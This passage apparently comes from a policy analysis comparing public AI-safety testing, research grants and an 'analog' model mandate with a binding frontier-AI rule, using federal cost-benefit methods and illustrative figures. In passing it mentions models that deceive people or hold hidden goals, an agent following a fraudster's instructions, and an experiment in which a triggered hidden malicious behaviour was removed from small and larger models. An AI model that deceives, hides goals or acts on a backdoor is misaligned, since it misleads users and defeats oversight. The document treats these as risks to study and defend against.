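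No leading developer appears to publish a full account of its safety spending. Suppose the largest American developers together employ 500 safety researchers, each costing $1 million a year including computing. They would spend $500 million a year, far more than the government spends on identifiable programmes. But the total depends heavily on who counts as a safety researcher, because some work, such as stopping a shopping agent from following a fraudster's instructions, both prevents harm and improves a product.

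A federal programme of $10 million or $20 million would therefore add little to the total amount of safety research. To be worthwhile, it would have to fund research that companies neglect, or pay people who can publish unfavourable findings about those companies.

### From a grant to a safer model

A grant reduces risk only if the research succeeds, developers use the result, and the result prevents some harm. As a formula:

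expected share of risk removed = chance of a useful result × chance of adoption × share of risk removed if adopted.

Suppose a programme has a 10 percent chance of producing a useful method, there is a 30 percent chance that developers would adopt that method, and adoption would remove 2 percent of the risk. The programme would then remove an expected 0.06 percent of the risk (0.10 × 0.30 × 0.02). If the risk amounts to an expected loss of $10 billion a year, that reduction is worth $6 million for each year the method keeps working. A $12 million programme would pay for itself in two such years, before discounting.

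Nobody knows these three numbers well. If each could be three times higher or lower, the expected benefit could be anywhere from about $220,000 to $162 million a year. Analysts can defend almost any conclusion within that range, so they need to state their assumptions.

The chance that at least one project succeeds depends partly on whether the projects could fail for the same reason. If ten projects each have an independent 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 percent. But if all ten rely on models writing out their reasoning, a change in how developers train models could cause them all to fail. A funder should therefore back competing approaches, including some that most reviewers doubt.

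Publicly funded research can also lag behind the models it is meant to make safer. NSF invited proposals for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems two weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4. A four-year project from the last round, which closed to applications in January 2024, could run into 2028. Its findings might still hold for the models of that year, but the researchers could not have run tests on similar models when they began. AI Forge limits projects to 12 months and updates its list of challenges every six months, which keeps the work current but favours problems that a team can solve in a year.

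Adoption is the main obstacle for methods that only a developer can use. A company will probably accept a free test that takes an afternoon, but it has much less reason to accept a training method that makes its model slower or less capable than a competitor's. A binding rule could make adoption more likely. If it raised the chance from 30 to 90 percent, the same research would be worth three times as much. Research funding and a rule can therefore be complements, and an analysis that treats them only as substitutes will undervalue both.

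Some defences don't need the developer's cooperation. A hospital can install a software patch whatever Anthropic or OpenAI decides, and the patch also helps against attackers who use Chinese open-weight models. Few other non-regulatory options offer any protection against those models.

### Grants, prizes and shared computing

A grant pays for effort, so it suits questions whose answers nobody can specify in advance. Kratsios and Vought encourage grants of five years or more, with the money set aside at the start, and also "fast grants" with applications of only a few pages and decisions within a month. Safety researchers could use fast grants to study newly discovered jailbreaks and long grants to develop a theory of why models deceive people, which may take years.

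A prize pays only for success, but the funder has to be able to recognise it. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, asked teams to build systems that find and repair software flaws without human help. The organisers planted 70 flaws, and the finalists' systems found 54 of them and patched 43. The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The winning team received $4 million, and DARPA had the finalists release their systems as open source.

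That contest worked because a judge can check whether a patch fixes a known flaw. A prize for proving that a model has no hidden goals would be much harder to judge, because an entrant might pass the judges' test even if the model had such goals. Kratsios and Vought want prizes to attract at least $3 of private investment for every federal dollar. A high ratio wouldn't show that the private money is new, since companies may have moved it from other safety work.

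Shared computing helps researchers who cannot afford to test their ideas. The National AI Research Resource pilot, which NSF launched in 2024, offers data and computing power, according to the House Science Committee (2026). AI Forge provides cloud computing and access to frontier models in addition to its grants. Access matters as much as computing power, because an interpretability researcher who cannot see inside a leading closed model has to study an open-weight one, and the findings may not apply to the closed model.

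However, general computing programmes may do little for safety. In October 2026 the White House announced a consortium of 15 universities to share large-scale AI computing. Gregory (2026), in *UK partners with regional universities in super intelligence computing consortium* (the "UK" is the University of Kentucky), describes the consortium's purpose as scientific research and does not mention safety. Agencies could reserve some of the computing time they fund for safety projects. Otherwise, it will probably go to fields with more applicants.

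### Can safety research make AI more dangerous?

Some safety research also makes models more capable. In 2017 Christiano, Leike and colleagues published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which described how to train a system on people's choices between its outputs. Several of them worked on AI safety and saw the method as a way to make systems do what people want. OpenAI later used the method to turn a language model that was awkward to use into ChatGPT, which greatly increased commercial investment in AI.

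AI Forge has more than one stated aim. In the National Science Foundation's *NSF and DARPA release new report and RFI*, NSF official Erwin Gianchandani said AI Forge would "propel advancements in AI capabilities" for national security. DARPA's *AI Forge* also presents the research as a way to speed up AI adoption by industry and federal agencies. If greater reliability led the military to give AI agents more dangerous tasks, some of the safety benefit would disappear.

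Funders can reduce this problem through the projects they choose. NSF's 2023 programme refused proposals that would increase safety "primarily as a downstream effect" of better performance on ordinary measures. That rule is sensible but hard to apply. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks closely tracked models' general capabilities, so a developer could report safety progress on such a benchmark by building a stronger model.

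Developers already spend tens of billions of dollars making models more capable, so a $20 million public programme is unlikely to speed them up much, although a rare breakthrough in training, like the 2017 method, can have effects that far exceed its cost. The same sum could noticeably enlarge a neglected area of safety research. Research on protecting model weights or repairing hospital software is much less likely to speed up capabilities, and companies have little reason to pay for most of it themselves.

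## How would Circular A-4 set these options beside a binding rule?

A $20 million research programme is hard to compare with a rule that costs companies hundreds of millions of dollars, because different people pay and the benefits arrive at different times. Under Circular A-4, the agency measures both against the same forecast of what would happen without them. It then adds up each option's costs and benefits to the whole country and looks for the one whose benefits exceed its costs by the most.

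### What the baseline already contains

Williams and Ellig's *Regulatory Oversight* recommends that the baseline forecast cover what the affected companies are doing, what they know and what they will probably do in the near future. For frontier AI in December 2026, the baseline includes CAISI's testing agreements with five developers, the pre-release access programme, the White House Accord, the companies' own safety policies, and state laws such as California's SB 53.

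Under Circular A-4, analysts count only the benefits a rule adds to what would happen without it. If a rule required every frontier developer to hire an outside evaluator, analysts would count little benefit at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have several. They would count the benefit at developers that have none, and any improvements at the others, such as a guarantee that a company could not cut off an evaluator after a bad report. The rule's measured cost would also be lower, because some companies already pay for part of what it requires.

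An analyst should assess programmes the same way. For the requested increase in CAISI's budget, this means comparing the extra $17.0 million with the extra testing it would buy, leaving out evaluations that CAISI would have done without the increase.

The baseline also has to account for change over time. The Mercatus Center's *The Role of Regulatory Impact Analysis in Federal Rulemaking* points out that a rule deserves credit even when a problem gets worse, if it would have been worse still without the rule. The 2023 version of Circular A-4 said this directly about harms that grow over time, according to the Regulatory Studies Center (2023). OMB has withdrawn that version, but the 2003 text also defines the baseline as a forecast. Open-weight models have followed closed ones by only months, so the risk could rise even if every voluntary programme continued. AI-assisted attacks could therefore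 become more common even after a successful rule took effect.

The baseline is harder to choose if Congress acts first. Suppose a statute required outside audits and let an agency decide how often. Under the 2003 circular, the agency would compare a rule that mostly repeated the statute with a world without the statute. It could analyse its choice of frequency separately, taking the statute as given. If the statute were the baseline for the whole rule, an agency could make an expensive rule look almost free by attributing nearly all the costs to Congress.

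### Will the voluntary programmes last?

Suppose that existing voluntary measures prevent 10 percent of the harm from frontier AI and cost companies $200 million a year. Suppose also that a binding rule would replace them, prevent 30 percent of the harm and cost $500 million.

If the voluntary measures would otherwise have continued, the rule prevents an extra 20 percent of the harm for an extra $300 million. If they would have collapsed, it prevents 30 percent for $500 million. Assuming collapse therefore increases both the rule's benefits and its costs. It raises the rule's net benefit only if the voluntary measures were worth more than the $200 million they cost.

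The record does not fully support assuming either that non-regulatory measures will persist or that they will collapse. CAISI's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic lasted through a change of president and a renegotiation, but Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and the National Science Foundation's safety programme closed after two years. Under the 2003 circular, analysts should consider several baselines when more than one is reasonable and the choice matters. An analysis of frontier AI should show the results under both persistence and collapse, and an agency should not assume collapse when assessing the rule and persistence when assessing the alternatives.

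Companies may cooperate with the voluntary programmes partly to head off legislation, so a government that firmly ruled out legislation might get less cooperation than it does today. A binding rule could also reduce cooperation, since a developer that must hand over certain information may stop volunteering anything else. An analyst should subtract that loss from the rule's benefits.

### Costs on each side

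| Cost | Voluntary programme | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|
| Government spending | Testers, grants, computing and higher contract prices | Drafting, inspections, enforcement and court cases |
| Economic burden of taxes | On the whole appropriation | On the agency's spending to run the rule |
| Companies' staff and equipment | Engineers who help testers; auditors hired under a pledge | Required tests, records, audits and security |
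| Delay | Waiting for a review that the company accepted | Waiting for required tests or approval |
| Leaks | Theft of models or secrets shared with officials | The same, if the rule requires companies to share them |

Staff time is a cost even if a company donates it. OMB's *Circular No. A-94 Revised* (1992), the guidance for federal spending programmes, defines the cost of a resource as the value of its best alternative use. If 20 engineers spend a month helping CAISI test a model, the cost is the value of the work they would otherwise have done, which could have been safety work.

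Taxes discourage some work and investment, so raising a dollar costs the economy more than a dollar. In the same circular, OMB puts this extra loss, called the excess burden, at about 25 cents per dollar raised and tells analysts to add a second calculation that multiplies public spending by 1.25. CAISI's requested $28.0 million would count as $35.0 million in that calculation.

The multiplier can make a rule look better in a comparison. If taxpayers pay for $100 million of testing, the cost is $125 million, but if a rule makes developers pay for the same tests, the cost appears to be $100 million. The difference is legitimate if the tax estimate is right, but that estimate is more than 30 years old, so an analyst should also show the results without the multiplier. User charges that work like market prices have no excess burden, so a testing service that developers chose to pay for might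 avoid it.

Leaks should have a separate line in the analysis because they can undo the benefit of testing. A stolen business plan costs a developer money, but stolen model weights could also give a hostile government or criminal group the capability that the testing was meant to keep from them.

### Payments that only move money

A transfer moves money from one person or company to another without using up resources. If a developer pays a $10 million fine, it loses what the Treasury gains, so the payment doesn't change the country's total wealth, but the hours lawyers spend arguing over the fine are a real cost. If a developer pays a fee for a government review, the analyst should count the reviewers' time once and not add the fee.

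Part of the cost of delay is also a transfer. In the earlier example, a 30-day wait cost a developer up to $150 million in profit. If $90 million of that went to other American developers, American companies as a group lost only $60 million. The analyst would then add the loss to customers who had to use a model they liked less. Profit that went to a foreign company would count in full as a loss, because both circulars focus on effects on Americans.

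Research grants mostly pay for people's time, which is a real cost. If a grant only raises researchers' salaries, the raise is a transfer, though the taxes that fund it still impose an excess burden.

When a grant crowds out private research, OMB tells analysts in Circular A-94 either to list the displaced research as a cost or to count only the net gain as a benefit.

Transfers are common in federal rules. OMB (2004) reviewed 37 major rules in the year to September 2003, and 25 implemented federal budget programmes, mostly by moving money from taxpayers to other groups. OMB left those payments out of its totals. Speck (2026), in *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates*, quotes Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center, who object that leaving out transfers ignores the reason for such rules. Their criticism has less force for AI safety, where the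 main aim is to prevent harm, but it does apply to who should pay for testing. Many people would think it fairer to charge developers than taxpayers. A net-benefit total does not reflect that view, so the analyst has to discuss it separately.

### Discount rates for rules and programmes

Circular A-94 applies to spending programmes with measurable effects lasting three years or more. Its 1992 text also mentions regulatory impact analysis, but executive orders and other circulars on the same subject take precedence, so rules fall under Circular A-4.

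*Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) withdrew the 2023 revision of A-94 and restored the 1992 text on April 8, 2025, about two months after the 2003 version of A-4 returned. For rules, the return to the 2003 A-4 replaced a single discount rate of 2 percent with rates of 3 and 7 percent, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. The 3 percent rate reflects how people trade present for future consumption, and the 7 percent rate reflects the return on private investment.

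| Type of analysis | Guidance in force | Annual discount rate, after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Costs and benefits of a rule | Circular A-4 (2003) | 3% and 7% |
| Costs and benefits of a public programme | Circular A-94 (1992) | 7%, with other rates as a check |
| Cheapest way to reach a fixed result | Circular A-94, 2026 rates | 1.1% to 2.0%, depending on length |
| Cost of a rule under Executive Order 14192 | OIRA accounting method | 7% |

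Using different discount rates for different options can distort the comparison. A policy that prevents $1 billion of harm ten years from now is worth $744 million today at 3 percent and $508 million at 7 percent. An agency that reported the rule at 3 percent and the research programme at 7 percent would make the same benefit look 46 percent larger for the rule. It should report every option at both rates, which both circulars allow. The 2003 A-4 also lets an agency add a lower rate as a further check if a policy would affect future generations.

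*2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) gives much lower rates for comparing different ways of reaching the same result, such as leasing or buying a building. These rates don't apply to regulatory analysis or to the costs and benefits of public investment. A testing programme and a binding rule would reduce risk by different amounts, so the rates can't be used to choose between them, though supporters of long-term research may find them attractive.

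Agencies also count a rule's costs separately under Executive Order 14192. Under OIRA's *Accounting Methods under EO 14192*, an ongoing cost of $200 million that begins in 2025 counts as $187 million because costs are discounted to 2024. Each further year of delay lowers the recorded figure by about another 7 percent. An agency short of offsets therefore has a small reason to start a rule later, even if the delay leaves the public exposed for longer.

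### Net benefits, ratios and combinations

Suppose a testing programme costs $20 million and prevents $100 million of expected harm, while a rule costs $500 million and prevents $900 million. The programme has the higher benefit-cost ratio, 5 compared with 1.8, but the rule has the larger net benefit, $400 million compared with $80 million. If the government could choose only one, it should choose the rule.

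Moving from the programme to the rule costs another $480 million and prevents another $800 million of harm, for an incremental net benefit of $320 million. The programme has a higher benefit-cost ratio because it prevents more harm per dollar, but its total net benefit is smaller.

A benefit-cost ratio also depends on whether an analyst counts savings as a benefit or as a reduction in costs. Suppose $10 million of the programme's $100 million benefit is money that developers save on their own tests. Subtracting that amount from the $20 million in costs instead raises the ratio from 5 to 9 ($90 million divided by $10 million), but the net benefit is $80 million either way. A ratio can still help an agency with a fixed budget decide which of many small grants to fund first.

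The government can also adopt both the rule and the testing programme. Suppose that together they would prevent $960 million of harm at a cost of $520 million. Compared with the rule alone, adding testing prevents another $60 million of harm for $20 million, which raises the net benefit from $400 million to $440 million. Testing adds less here than it would on its own because the two overlap. Other pairs reinforce each other, as when a rule makes developers adopt a method that public research produced. An agency that analyses each option only by itself will miss both effects.

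Analysts should break the rule into its provisions in the same way. EPA tells its economists to analyse distinct provisions both separately and together, because a package with positive net benefits can contain a provision whose costs exceed its benefits. A frontier AI rule might require incident reports, outside audits and a 90-day wait before release. If the reports and audits produced most of the benefit and the wait most of the cost, the total for the package would not show that the rule would be better without the wait.

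The six non-regulatory options and one rule allow 128 combinations, including doing nothing, before anyone varies their size or design, which is too many to analyse. Deacon observes in *Identifying Alternatives* that an agency cannot use cost-benefit analysis to choose which options to study, because their costs and benefits are unknown until someone studies them. The agency has to use judgement, and a biased agency can leave a good alternative off the list. EPA recommends analysing at least three options. If the options differ in more than strictness, one should bring greater benefits than the agency's choice and another should cost less. For frontier AI, a sensible shortlist would include the strongest realistic package of programmes, a narrow rule, a broader rule, and a rule combined with public testing.

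### When nobody can put a price on the benefit

The costs of an AI rule are mostly salaries, computers and delay, which analysts know how to estimate. The main benefit is a lower chance of a disaster that has never happened. Under the 2003 circular, agencies should put a dollar value on an effect where they can and measure it in other units where they cannot. If they cannot measure it at all, they should describe it and explain why it matters. For example, an agency might report how many days of warning a test gives software companies, even if it cannot put a dollar value on them.

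Executive Order 12866 allows a rule whose measured benefits are smaller than its costs if unmeasured benefits justify the difference. Williams and Ellig accept this, using the example of airport security, but argue that agencies still need evidence that the unmeasured benefit is likely. An agency would therefore have to show that a rule is likely to prevent a catastrophe, not only that the catastrophe would be terrible.

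Break-even analysis turns the question around. It asks how effective an option must be for its benefits to equal its costs:

share of risk that must be removed = annual cost of the option ÷ expected annual loss in the baseline.

If the baseline has a 1 percent chance each year of a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion a year. A rule costing $500 million a year must remove 5 percent of the risk to break even. If the chance is only 0.1 percent, the rule must remove half of it. The Department of Homeland Security has often used this approach for rules against terrorism, another risk that is hard to estimate from past events.

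The method shows what people must believe to support a rule, but not whether that belief is true. It can also favour cheap programmes, as a ratio can. A $12 million research programme has to remove only 0.12 percent of the same $10 billion risk, which sounds much easier than the 5 percent required of a $500 million rule. But the programme might remove barely more than 0.12 percent while the rule removes far more than 5 percent. To choose between a $20 million programme and the $500 million rule, the analyst should ask whether the rule would remove at least another 4.8 percent of the risk.

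When benefits or costs are very uncertain, an agency can also have reason to learn more before regulating. EPA lists a voluntary programme, a pilot project or more data collection as possible options in that situation. An agency could run a larger testing programme for a year and then decide on a rule. It would count the value of what it learned as a benefit and the risk during that year as a cost, which could be large if models were improving quickly.

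### Options an agency cannot carry out

Under the reinstated 2003 circular, an agency should analyse options outside its authority. It should also identify the legal constraints that rule out the best option and estimate their cost to the public. The withdrawn 2023 version was weaker on this last point, saying only that agencies "may consider" doing so, as EPA quotes it.

The estimate is the net benefit of the best option overall minus that of the best option the agency can carry out. If a fully funded testing laboratory would produce $300 million in net benefits and the best available rule $200 million, the missing appropriation costs the public $100 million in net benefits. Congress could use that figure when it writes a budget.

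Agencies can also misuse such options. If an agency rejected a rule in favor of an unfunded laboratory, and Congress never funded the laboratory, the public would be left with the baseline. The analysis should therefore name both the best option overall and the best one available now.

Courts sometimes require more than the executive order can. In *Chamber of Commerce v. SEC* (2005), the D.C. Circuit faulted the Securities and Exchange Commission for requiring mutual funds to have independent chairs without adequately considering a milder proposal that funds disclose whether their chairs were independent. *Legal Requirements for Early Public Input on Regulatory Alternatives* (Holman, 2020) describes similar rulings under the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which protects small businesses and other small organisations. In 1998 a court sent a shark-fishing quota back to the Commerce Department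 because the department had not assessed less burdensome alternatives.

That act would probably not apply to a rule limited to the largest AI developers, but it could apply to one that reached many small companies with open-weight models. Neither route would force an agency to examine every possible programme. An agency would still take a legal risk if it ignored a specific, well-documented proposal to use testing instead of a mandate.

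### How well agencies compare alternatives in practice

The Mercatus Center scored the analyses for 87 regulations from 2008 and 2009. Seven listed no alternatives. Nearly 40 percent did not address which option would maximise net benefits, and over 43 percent did not compare cost-effectiveness.

Some agencies considered only their own proposal and doing nothing, as the Interior Department did for a 2008 programme on abandoned mines. Others listed alternatives and dismissed them without evidence. In a 2008 analysis of crane safety, the Labor Department mentioned that unsafe companies might have to pay higher wages and insurance premiums, but gave no data on whether these costs would make them safer. An agency writing an AI rule could dismiss the White House Accord in the same way.

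The Energy Department did much better with its 2009 standards on water heaters and pool heaters. It considered eight alternatives, including voluntary efficiency targets, rebates, tax credits and bulk purchases by the government. Several resemble the options for frontier AI, so agencies can analyse voluntary commitments and government purchasing alongside a mandate. The department had an easier job, though, because it could measure how much energy a heater used and how many people bought one.

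Agencies often choose a rule first and analyse it afterwards. Williams and Ellig suggest looking for signs of this, such as a rule that began as an advisory committee's recommendation, or an analysis with many pages on the chosen option and few on the others. This could happen with frontier AI. If the Super Intelligence Force decided to write the Accord into regulation before an agency began its analysis, a comparison with public testing or research funding would come too late to influence the choice.

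## What does a worked comparison show?

Working through one example shows which assumptions decide the choice between a rule and its alternatives. In this example the voluntary arrangements of December 2026 continue as the baseline, and the government considers adding one of four packages:

1. more public testing and research, with no new legal duty;
2. a binding rule that makes every frontier developer test each major model and wait 30 days before releasing it;
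3. the rule and the programmes together;
4. a very cheap mandate, under which developers publish a small "analog" of each frontier model for outsiders to study.

### The formula and the break-even point

The benefit of each package is the harm it prevents in an average year:

annual benefit = p × L × c × e.

Here p is the baseline probability of a catastrophe in a given year, and L is the loss if it happens. Coverage, c, is the share of the risk that the package reaches, and effectiveness, e, is the fraction of that share it removes. The example uses the same illustrative figures as before, a 1 percent probability and a $1 trillion loss, because nobody has a reliable estimate of either.

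Federal agencies put a dollar value on preventing a death, called the value of a statistical life, based on what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $132 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $13.2 million to prevent one expected death, which is the value the Transportation Department used for 2023. At that value, $1 trillion corresponds to about 76,000 deaths, which is low for a pandemic. One million American deaths would come to $13.2 trillion before counting any economic damage.

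The break-even test can also be stated as a cut in probability. A package lowers the annual probability by p × c × e, so one that costs C breaks even at:

required cut in annual probability = C ÷ L.

If a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, a $100 million programme must cut its annual probability by 1 in 10,000 to break even, for example from 1 percent to 0.99 percent. A $1 billion rule must cut it by 1 in 1,000, from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. If the catastrophe would kill a million Americans, the same rule must cut it by only 1 in 13,200. The baseline probability limits how large a cut is possible, although it does not appear in this formula. No rule can cut the probability by 1 in 1,000 if the baseline is only 1 in 2,000.

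### What the programmes and the rule would cost

CAISI's current budget, $11.0 million according to Gates and Szakal, is a realistic starting point for the first package. The $28.0 million proposed for fiscal year 2027 was still a request in mid-November, when the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released five of that year's funding bills.

In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to put CAISI into law, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan also released a discussion draft that month, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, that would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI through fiscal year 2029, according to Tech Jack Solutions, a technology website. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have to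 provide the money. The example assumes CAISI receives the full $100 million, an increase of $89 million, and adds an illustrative $11 million for research grants.

In this illustration, the rule costs $1 billion a year, mostly from delay. If six developers each release one major model a year, and each 30-day wait costs $150 million as assumed earlier, the waits cost $900 million. Tests, security, paperwork and enforcement cost the other $100 million. This would be a large mandate by federal standards, since the Congressional Budget Office (CBO 2026) puts the Unfunded Mandates Reform Act's threshold for costly private-sector mandates at $214 million a year.

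Published compliance estimates are far lower because they mostly cover paperwork. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring companies to report quarterly on their largest training runs and then answer questions about security and safety tests. The department estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year for zero to 15 companies (Federal Register, 2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind the proposal in January 2025.

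The department did not convert those hours into dollars. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) calculates that 15 companies would spend 333 hours each. At $100.61 an hour, the rate for lawyers in a California study it cites, that is about $34,000 a company. Three trade groups told the department that its estimate was too low. The head of a company that makes cryptocurrency payment tools guessed that the cost would be $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company.

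Rinehart also used several language models to estimate the burden of New York's RAISE Act, a state law on frontier AI safety. *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025) reports estimates of 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These figures are chatbot guesses published in an article opposing the bill. They also apply to an earlier version of the law, which New York amended in March 2026 to bring it close to California's, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*.

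Estimates for the European Union's AI Act vary even more. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites one estimate of up to €400,000 for some systems and another of up to 17 percent of development costs. For a model that cost $1 billion to develop, 17 percent would be $170 million. Neither estimate is specific to frontier models.

Even if six developers each paid the executive's highest figure for paperwork, the total would be $4.9 million, about half a percent of the rule's assumed cost. A frontier AI rule is therefore expensive mainly if it delays companies.

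### Why counting companies overstates coverage

If five of six developers join a testing programme, participation is 83 percent. But if each of the five carries 10 percent of the risk and the sixth, which has the weakest safeguards, carries the other half, the programme covers 5 × 10 percent, or 50 percent, of the risk.

The difference matters because the benefit is proportional to coverage. If the programmes remove 6 percent of the risk they cover, an analyst who used 83 percent as the coverage would report a benefit of $500 million a year instead of the correct $300 million. The mistake is easy to make because agencies know how many companies have signed up, but nobody has measured how the risk is divided among them. Developers with something to hide also have the most reason not to sign up.

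A binding rule would apply to all six, but the example assumes 90 percent coverage because some developers may evade it. How many evade it depends partly on the penalties. Senator Mark Warner's Secure A.I. Development Act would require developers to give the NSA their models at least 21 days before release. The minimum fine is $100,000 for each day that a non-compliant model stays available, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). For a developer making an extra $5 million a day in profit from the model, that minimum would be 2 percent of the extra profit. Regulators could seek more than the minimum, and many customers would avoid an unlawful product, but some developers might still not comply.

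### The result

The effectiveness figures are the weakest part of the example. The programmes remove 6 percent of the risk they cover, slightly more than the roughly 5 percent gain typical of voluntary energy programmes. The figures for the other packages have no comparable basis.

| Package | Extra cost per year | Coverage (illustrative) | Covered risk removed (illustrative) | Annual benefit | Net benefit | Benefit-cost ratio |
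|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes | $100 million | 50% | 6% | $300 million | $200 million | 3.0 |
| Binding rule | $1,000 million | 90% | 20% | $1,800 million | $800 million | 1.8 |
| Rule and programmes | $1,100 million | 90% | 25% | $2,250 million | $1,150 million | 2.0 |
| Analog mandate | $2.2 million | 90% | 0.1% | $9 million | $6.8 million | 4.0 |

The programmes return $3 per dollar of cost and the rule returns $1.80, but the rule's net benefit is four times as large. By the circular's net-benefit test, which Dudley (2025) quotes in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis*, the rule is better than the programmes, and the two together are better than either alone. Adding the programmes to the rule costs another $100 million and prevents another $450 million of harm.

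Counting the economic burden of taxes at 25 cents per dollar lowers the programmes' net benefit to $175 million and leaves the ranking unchanged. Discounting has a larger effect if the benefits arrive late. If the whole $300 million benefit came ten years after the spending, it would be worth $152 million at a 7 percent discount rate, and the net benefit would fall to $52 million.

The 30-day wait needs a separate test because it accounts for $900 million of the rule's cost. The wait alone must remove 10 percent of the covered risk to justify that cost. Without the wait, a rule that cost $100 million and removed 10 percent of the covered risk would have the same $800 million net benefit as the full rule.

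### Where the ranking changes

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others. The figures are net benefits in millions of dollars a year.

| Change | Programmes | Rule | Rule and programmes | Analog mandate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 800 | 1,150 | 7 | Rule and programmes |
| Programmes cover 83% of the risk | 400 | 800 | 1,150 | 7 | Rule and programmes |
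| Mandates cover only 50% of the risk | 200 | 0 | 150 | 3 | Programmes |
| Packages with the rule are half as effective | 200 | −100 | 25 | 7 | Programmes |
| Baseline probability is 0.5% | 50 | −100 | 25 | 2 | Programmes |
| Baseline probability is 0.1% | −70 | −820 | −875 | −1 | No new action |
| Loss is $10 trillion | 2,900 | 17,000 | 21,400 | 88 | Rule and programmes |

The combined package has the largest net benefit when the baseline probability is above about 0.51 percent a year. Between 0.34 and 0.51 percent the programmes do, and between 0.25 and 0.34 percent the analog mandate does. Below 0.25 percent no package covers its cost. Two analysts who agree on everything else could therefore choose differently if one puts the annual risk at 1 in 100 and the other at 1 in 250.

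The combined package also loses its lead if its coverage falls below 52 percent or its effectiveness below about 14 percent. Coverage could easily fall that far. If the sixth developer is a foreign company that publishes its model weights, an American rule may cover no more of the risk than the voluntary programmes do, and the rule alone would then only break even.

The example also omits the potentially large cost to people who have to wait for better models. The legal scholar John McGinnis, quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), sees an "overwhelming case" against regulating AI for existential risk now, partly because regulation would slow progress that brings extraordinary benefits. This is a strong objection to the 30-day wait. If a year's improvement in frontier models is worth $100 billion a year to users beyond what they pay, getting it 30 days late costs them $8.2 billion.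 The rule's $800 million net benefit would disappear if the improvement were worth more than $9.7 billion a year. That is easy to believe, since OpenAI alone takes in about $50 billion a year.

This is a good reason to run the government's tests alongside the company's own, or to drop the wait, but it is a much weaker objection to required tests and incident reports that cause no delay.

### When the rule depends on public testing

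In the main example, private evaluators can do the testing that the rule requires. But they might lack the classified knowledge needed to judge weapons risks. In that case, the rule alone might remove only 5 percent of the covered risk, while the rule and the programmes together might still remove 25 percent.

The rule by itself would then prevent $450 million of harm at a cost of $1 billion, a net loss of $550 million. Spending another $100 million on public testing and research would prevent a further $1.8 billion of harm, so the rule and the programmes together would still have a net benefit of $1,150 million. An agency that assessed the rule and the programmes only separately would choose the programmes alone and miss the best option, which is to use both.

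Several bills in Congress depend on public testers or would give them a central role. The Obernolte–Trahan draft would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire outside auditors certified by CAISI, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes another bill, which would have the Energy Department itself run the attacks on each model. Developers would have to take part or face penalties of at least $1 million a day.

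Testing capacity also affects which models a rule can cover. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that until agencies can evaluate risks well, the cost of a model or the computing power used to train it may be the only workable trigger. The 2024 Commerce proposal used a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Such a trigger is simple to apply, but it can include a large harmless model and miss a smaller dangerous one.

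A rule without enough testers would also create a queue. If six developers each submitted six models and updates a year, CAISI would have 36 evaluations to do. At the earlier rough estimate of $500,000 each, these would cost $18 million, more than CAISI's present budget. A backlog that delayed each developer's main release by another ten days would cost $300 million in lost profit, three times the cost of the whole programme package.

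### How cheap is the analog mandate?

Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose the analog mandate as a way to improve safety without slowing innovation. A developer would train a small model with 0.5 to 5 percent as many parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) as its frontier model. It would train the small model on the same data and also to imitate the large one. The developer would publish the small model's weights one to three months after releasing the frontier model, so that outside researchers could look for safety methods that also work on the large model.

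They put the cost of an analog with 8 billion parameters at $92,759, including about $70,000 for the initial training. Doubling this to cover staff, as they suggest, gives about $186,000 per model. For an illustrative 12 models a year, the total is $2.2 million, so the mandate breaks even if it cuts the annual probability of a $1 trillion catastrophe by about 1 in 450,000.

That cost is probably much too low. The estimate allows 5,700 hours of processor time for the initial training, but Meta reported using 1.46 million hours to train the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 in 2024. At the proposal's price of $12.29 an hour, Meta's figure comes to about $18 million. The proposal calls for the same training data as the frontier model, so a developer could not lower the cost by using much less. Large developers pay less than list price for computing, but even at a quarter of that price,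 12 analogs would cost $54 million a year, six times the assumed benefit.

The benefit is also uncertain. Upadhyay and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers found an adjustment that removed a hidden malicious behaviour from a small model. When the researchers transferred the adjustment to larger models, the behaviour fell from nearly 100 percent of triggered cases to under 5 percent. But in the transfer experiments that Upadhyay and colleagues describe in detail, the larger model was at most eight times the size of the smaller one, whereas under the mandate it would be 20 to 200 times the size. They acknowledge that some behaviours may appear only in the largest models.

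Publishing the analogs could also help attackers practise ways around the frontier model's safeguards. If that raised the total risk by 0.07 percent, it would cancel the mandate's net benefit in the main example. Upadhyay and colleagues recommend a voluntary or subsidised first year, a sensible way to check the costs and dangers before imposing a mandate.

### What the arithmetic cannot settle

The calculation assumes a baseline probability, but experts disagree about what it is. Suppose nine of ten experts put the annual risk at 0.1 percent and the other puts it at 9.1 percent. The average, 1 percent, favours the combined package, while the median, 0.1 percent, favours doing nothing. Expected-value reasoning normally uses the average, but the decision on a billion-dollar rule would then depend on one person's estimate, and more arithmetic cannot show whether that person knows something the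 others do not.

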